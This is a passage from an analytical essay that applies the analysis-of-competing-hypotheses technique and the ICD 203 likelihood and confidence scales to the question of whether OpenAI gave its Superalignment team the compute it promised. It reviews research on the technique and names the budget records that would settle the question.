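Richards Heuer, a former CIA analyst, developed a technique called analysis of competing hypotheses for cases like this. The analyst lists every reasonable explanation, lists the evidence, and fills in a matrix showing whether each item fits each explanation. The analyst then looks for the explanation with the least evidence against it, instead of the one with the most in its favour. Heuer recommended this because, as he argued in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), people tend to settle on a favourite explanation early and collect support for it, although much of that support would fit the alternatives equally well.

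Three explanations seem reasonable. OpenAI's leaders may have broken the promise, knowing the team was due a large share of compute but failing to provide it, by decision or neglect. They may have planned to deliver most of it later. Or the two sides may have understood the promise differently, with leaders counting compute for all safety work while the researchers expected it for their own field.

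| Evidence | Broken promise | Planned for later | Different meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The team got far less than 20 percent | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Leaders routinely refused its requests for extra compute | Fits | Somewhat against | Fits |
| Nobody told the team how OpenAI would count or schedule the 20 percent | Fits | Against | Fits |
| Leike said in 2023 that the compute was not necessarily for his team | Somewhat against | Fits | Somewhat against |
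| OpenAI described its work on current models as separate | Fits | Fits | Against |
| Aschenbrenner says OpenAI didn't keep the commitment | Fits | Somewhat against | Fits |
| OpenAI disbanded the team after ten months | Fits | Somewhat against | Fits |
| OpenAI said in 2024 that it was upholding a multi-year promise | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| In 2026 an OpenAI representative seemed not to recognise existential safety as a field of work | Fits | Against | Fits |

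The tiny first-year share in the first row is the most striking fact in the dispute, but we would expect it whether the promise was broken, delayed or misunderstood. OpenAI's statement that it is keeping its word doesn't help us tell these explanations apart either, since it would probably say so in all three cases.

The refused requests are more useful because the team wouldn't have kept asking for compute it didn't yet need. A slow start could otherwise have been sensible, since Leike told Filan in 2023 that the team still had to work out how to spend so much compute wisely. Aschenbrenner's account of the promise's purpose also counts against a planned delay. If OpenAI set the compute aside to protect long-term research from more urgent demands, postponing most of it to the fourth year would have removed that protection.

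The last row comes from Tech Brew's account of the *New Yorker* article. When the magazine asked to interview researchers working on existential safety, the company's representative answered, "That's not, like, a thing." The remark is weak evidence of what the company's researchers were doing, because the press officer may have been confused. But it appeared three months before the start of the fourth year. If the company was about to deliver most of the compute, it should by then have had a large programme ready to use it.

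The matrix has five items against a planned delay, two against different meanings and one against a broken promise. That is good reason to doubt the planned delay, but the other two explanations are too close to separate by counting. Leike's interviews leave less room for a misunderstanding, because he and OpenAI agreed in 2023 that other teams could use the compute. They could still have disagreed about whether work on ChatGPT counted, though OpenAI's leaders would then have had to overlook their own announcement. The count also unfairly favors a broken promise, which fits almost any evidence of a shortage, partly because it covers both deliberate refusal and neglect.

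### Does the technique improve judgement?

The experimental evidence is discouraging. In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2008), Lehner, Adelman and colleagues tested the technique on 24 people. It reduced participants' bias towards the explanation they already favoured, but only among those with no professional experience of analysis.

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) randomly assigned 50 intelligence analysts to work with or without the technique. The analysts trained in it did not follow all its steps. The evidence on whether it reduced bias was mixed, and it may have made their judgements less consistent and less accurate.

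In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (2018), Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami gave analysts a task with a known answer, which was to estimate the probability that a person belonged to each of four groups. Analysts using the technique were better at judging which information was useful, but those without it gave slightly more accurate probabilities. The researchers reduced the average error by 61 percent by adjusting each analyst's probabilities to be consistent with each other and then averaging them across analysts.

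A small team can do a simple version of this. Suppose one reader puts the probability of a broken promise at 60 percent, a planned delay at 30 and different meanings at 40. These add up to 130, so the team divides each by 1.3 to make them total 100, which gives about 46, 23 and 31. If a second reader gives 50, 10 and 40, the averages are about 48, 17 and 35. The readers should make their estimates before they discuss them, or the second may copy the first.

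In a later experiment, Karvetski, Mandel and Irwin (2020) found that neither the technique nor a step-by-step method for applying Bayes' rule helped people deal with correlated evidence. This matters for insider claims because a matrix treats each row as a separate item, even when several rows come from the same source. Aschenbrenner could have been one of Kahn's sources, in which case the rows on refused requests, the missing schedule and the broken commitment might all depend partly on him.

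These experiments measured how accurately people estimated probabilities, mostly in artificial tasks where they were given the evidence. They didn't test whether a matrix helps an investigator notice missing evidence or helps a critic find the weak step in an argument. Those possible benefits are better reasons to use a matrix here than the totals at the bottom of it.

### Likelihood and confidence

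US intelligence analysts have to express their conclusions in standard terms, so that "likely" doesn't mean 55 percent to the writer and 90 percent to the reader. Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards*, gives two terms for each range of probability.

| Words | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance, or remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely, or highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely, or improbable | 20–45% |
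| Roughly even chance, or roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely, or probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely, or highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain, or nearly certain | 95–99% |

Likelihood is the probability that something happened or will happen. Confidence describes the basis for a judgement of likelihood, including the amount and quality of the evidence and how well the analyst understands the subject. If a coin has landed heads in half of 10,000 tosses, we can say with high confidence that it has an even chance of landing heads. If a stranger produces a bent coin, we might still say that the chance is even, but with low confidence, and ten tosses could change our minds.

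Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because a reader could take "high confidence" to mean "very probable". US agencies' "high confidence" in Curveball's account of mobile laboratories shows why a confidence level needs its own justification.

### The verdict

| Reading of the promise | Likelihood | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20 percent for the team from the start | It is almost certain that the team never received this. | High. Several people with access agree, and OpenAI has not publicly claimed otherwise. |
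| 5 percent a year for the team | It is very likely that the team received less than this. | Moderate. The best figure comes from unnamed sources, and its base is unclear. |
| 20 percent for superintelligence alignment by July 2027 | There is a roughly even chance that OpenAI will have provided this. | Low. OpenAI has published no figures, and the amount depends on which research counts. |
| 20 percent for all safety work by July 2027 | It is likely that OpenAI will have provided this. | Low. The category is broad, and again there are no figures. |

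Kahn's article is almost enough by itself to settle the first reading, but it is much weaker evidence on the second, because a team with 5 percent would also have fallen far short of 20 percent and might also have had requests refused. The judgement on the second reading therefore depends heavily on the figure of 1 to 2 percent in *The New Yorker*.

The third reading gets an even chance, even though OpenAI disbanded the team, because the promise covers a fixed amount of 2023 computing power. OpenAI has grown so much since then that a modest share of its current computing power could be enough. Its work on aligning its newest models might also count. However, OpenAI has given little sign of a programme like the one it described in 2023, and as of December 2026 it has seven months left.

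The third reading is also the best interpretation of the announcement, so the claim as stated is partly wrong. OpenAI very probably gave the Superalignment team much less compute than the team's members and many readers expected, but it didn't clearly promise the team a share of its own. Until July 2027, a headline saying that OpenAI "broke its promise" would go beyond the evidence. A fair headline would say that OpenAI starved the team it had called its chief bet of compute, and hasn't shown that it used the compute on the same problem elsewhere.

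OpenAI's leaders are unlikely to have had a definite plan to deliver most of the compute later. Confidence in this judgement is low because only one unnamed person described the missing schedule, and leaders could have had a plan they didn't share with the team.

### What if two sources share a root?

The verdict on 5 percent a year depends the most on whether the sources are independent. *The New Yorker* and Kahn may have spoken to some of the same people, since both were looking for insiders who knew about a team of 25. Their figures are also suspiciously similar. In 2024 Kahn's source mentioned "1% or 2%" as a hypothetical share for the early years, and in 2026 the magazine reported 1 to 2 percent as the real one. The source may have chosen the example because it was close to what the team was getting, and the same person may later have given the magazine its figure. The match could also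 be a coincidence, since these are obvious numbers to choose for a small share.

Suppose a reader starts with an even chance that the team received less than 5 percent, and gives Kahn's report an invented likelihood ratio of 2 and the *New Yorker* figure an invented ratio of 3. If the two are independent, the odds become 6 to 1, or about 86 percent, which is "very likely". If both come from the same person, the reader should count only the more specific report, which makes the odds 3 to 1, or 75 percent, and the verdict "likely".

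The verdict on 20 percent from the start would barely change. Aschenbrenner supports it under his own name, and OpenAI told the senators that the promise had never been for one team, which would be an odd defence if the team had received the full amount.

### The record that would settle it

OpenAI's quarterly compute budgets from July 2023 to May 2024, together with the July 2023 list of chips in use and on order, would settle both readings that concern the team. These records would show how much compute the team asked for, how much it got, on which hardware, and out of what total. Murati and McGrew could explain the refusals, but their memories would be a poor substitute for the figures.

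For the other two readings, an investigator would need the same budgets up to July 2027 and OpenAI's rule for deciding what counts as superintelligence alignment or safety work. That rule is becoming more important. According to The Next Web, when OpenAI's head of safety systems left, a senior colleague told staff that safety work should be integrated with frontier model development. This may well make the models safer, but one training run could then count as safety research, product development or both.

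The senators could get further by asking OpenAI only what percentage of the computing power it had secured by July 5, 2023 went to superintelligence alignment in each quarter since. OpenAI could answer with a row of numbers that would reveal little about its current capacity. If it replied that it had never tracked this, it would be admitting that it couldn't have known whether it was keeping the promise when it told the Senate that it was.
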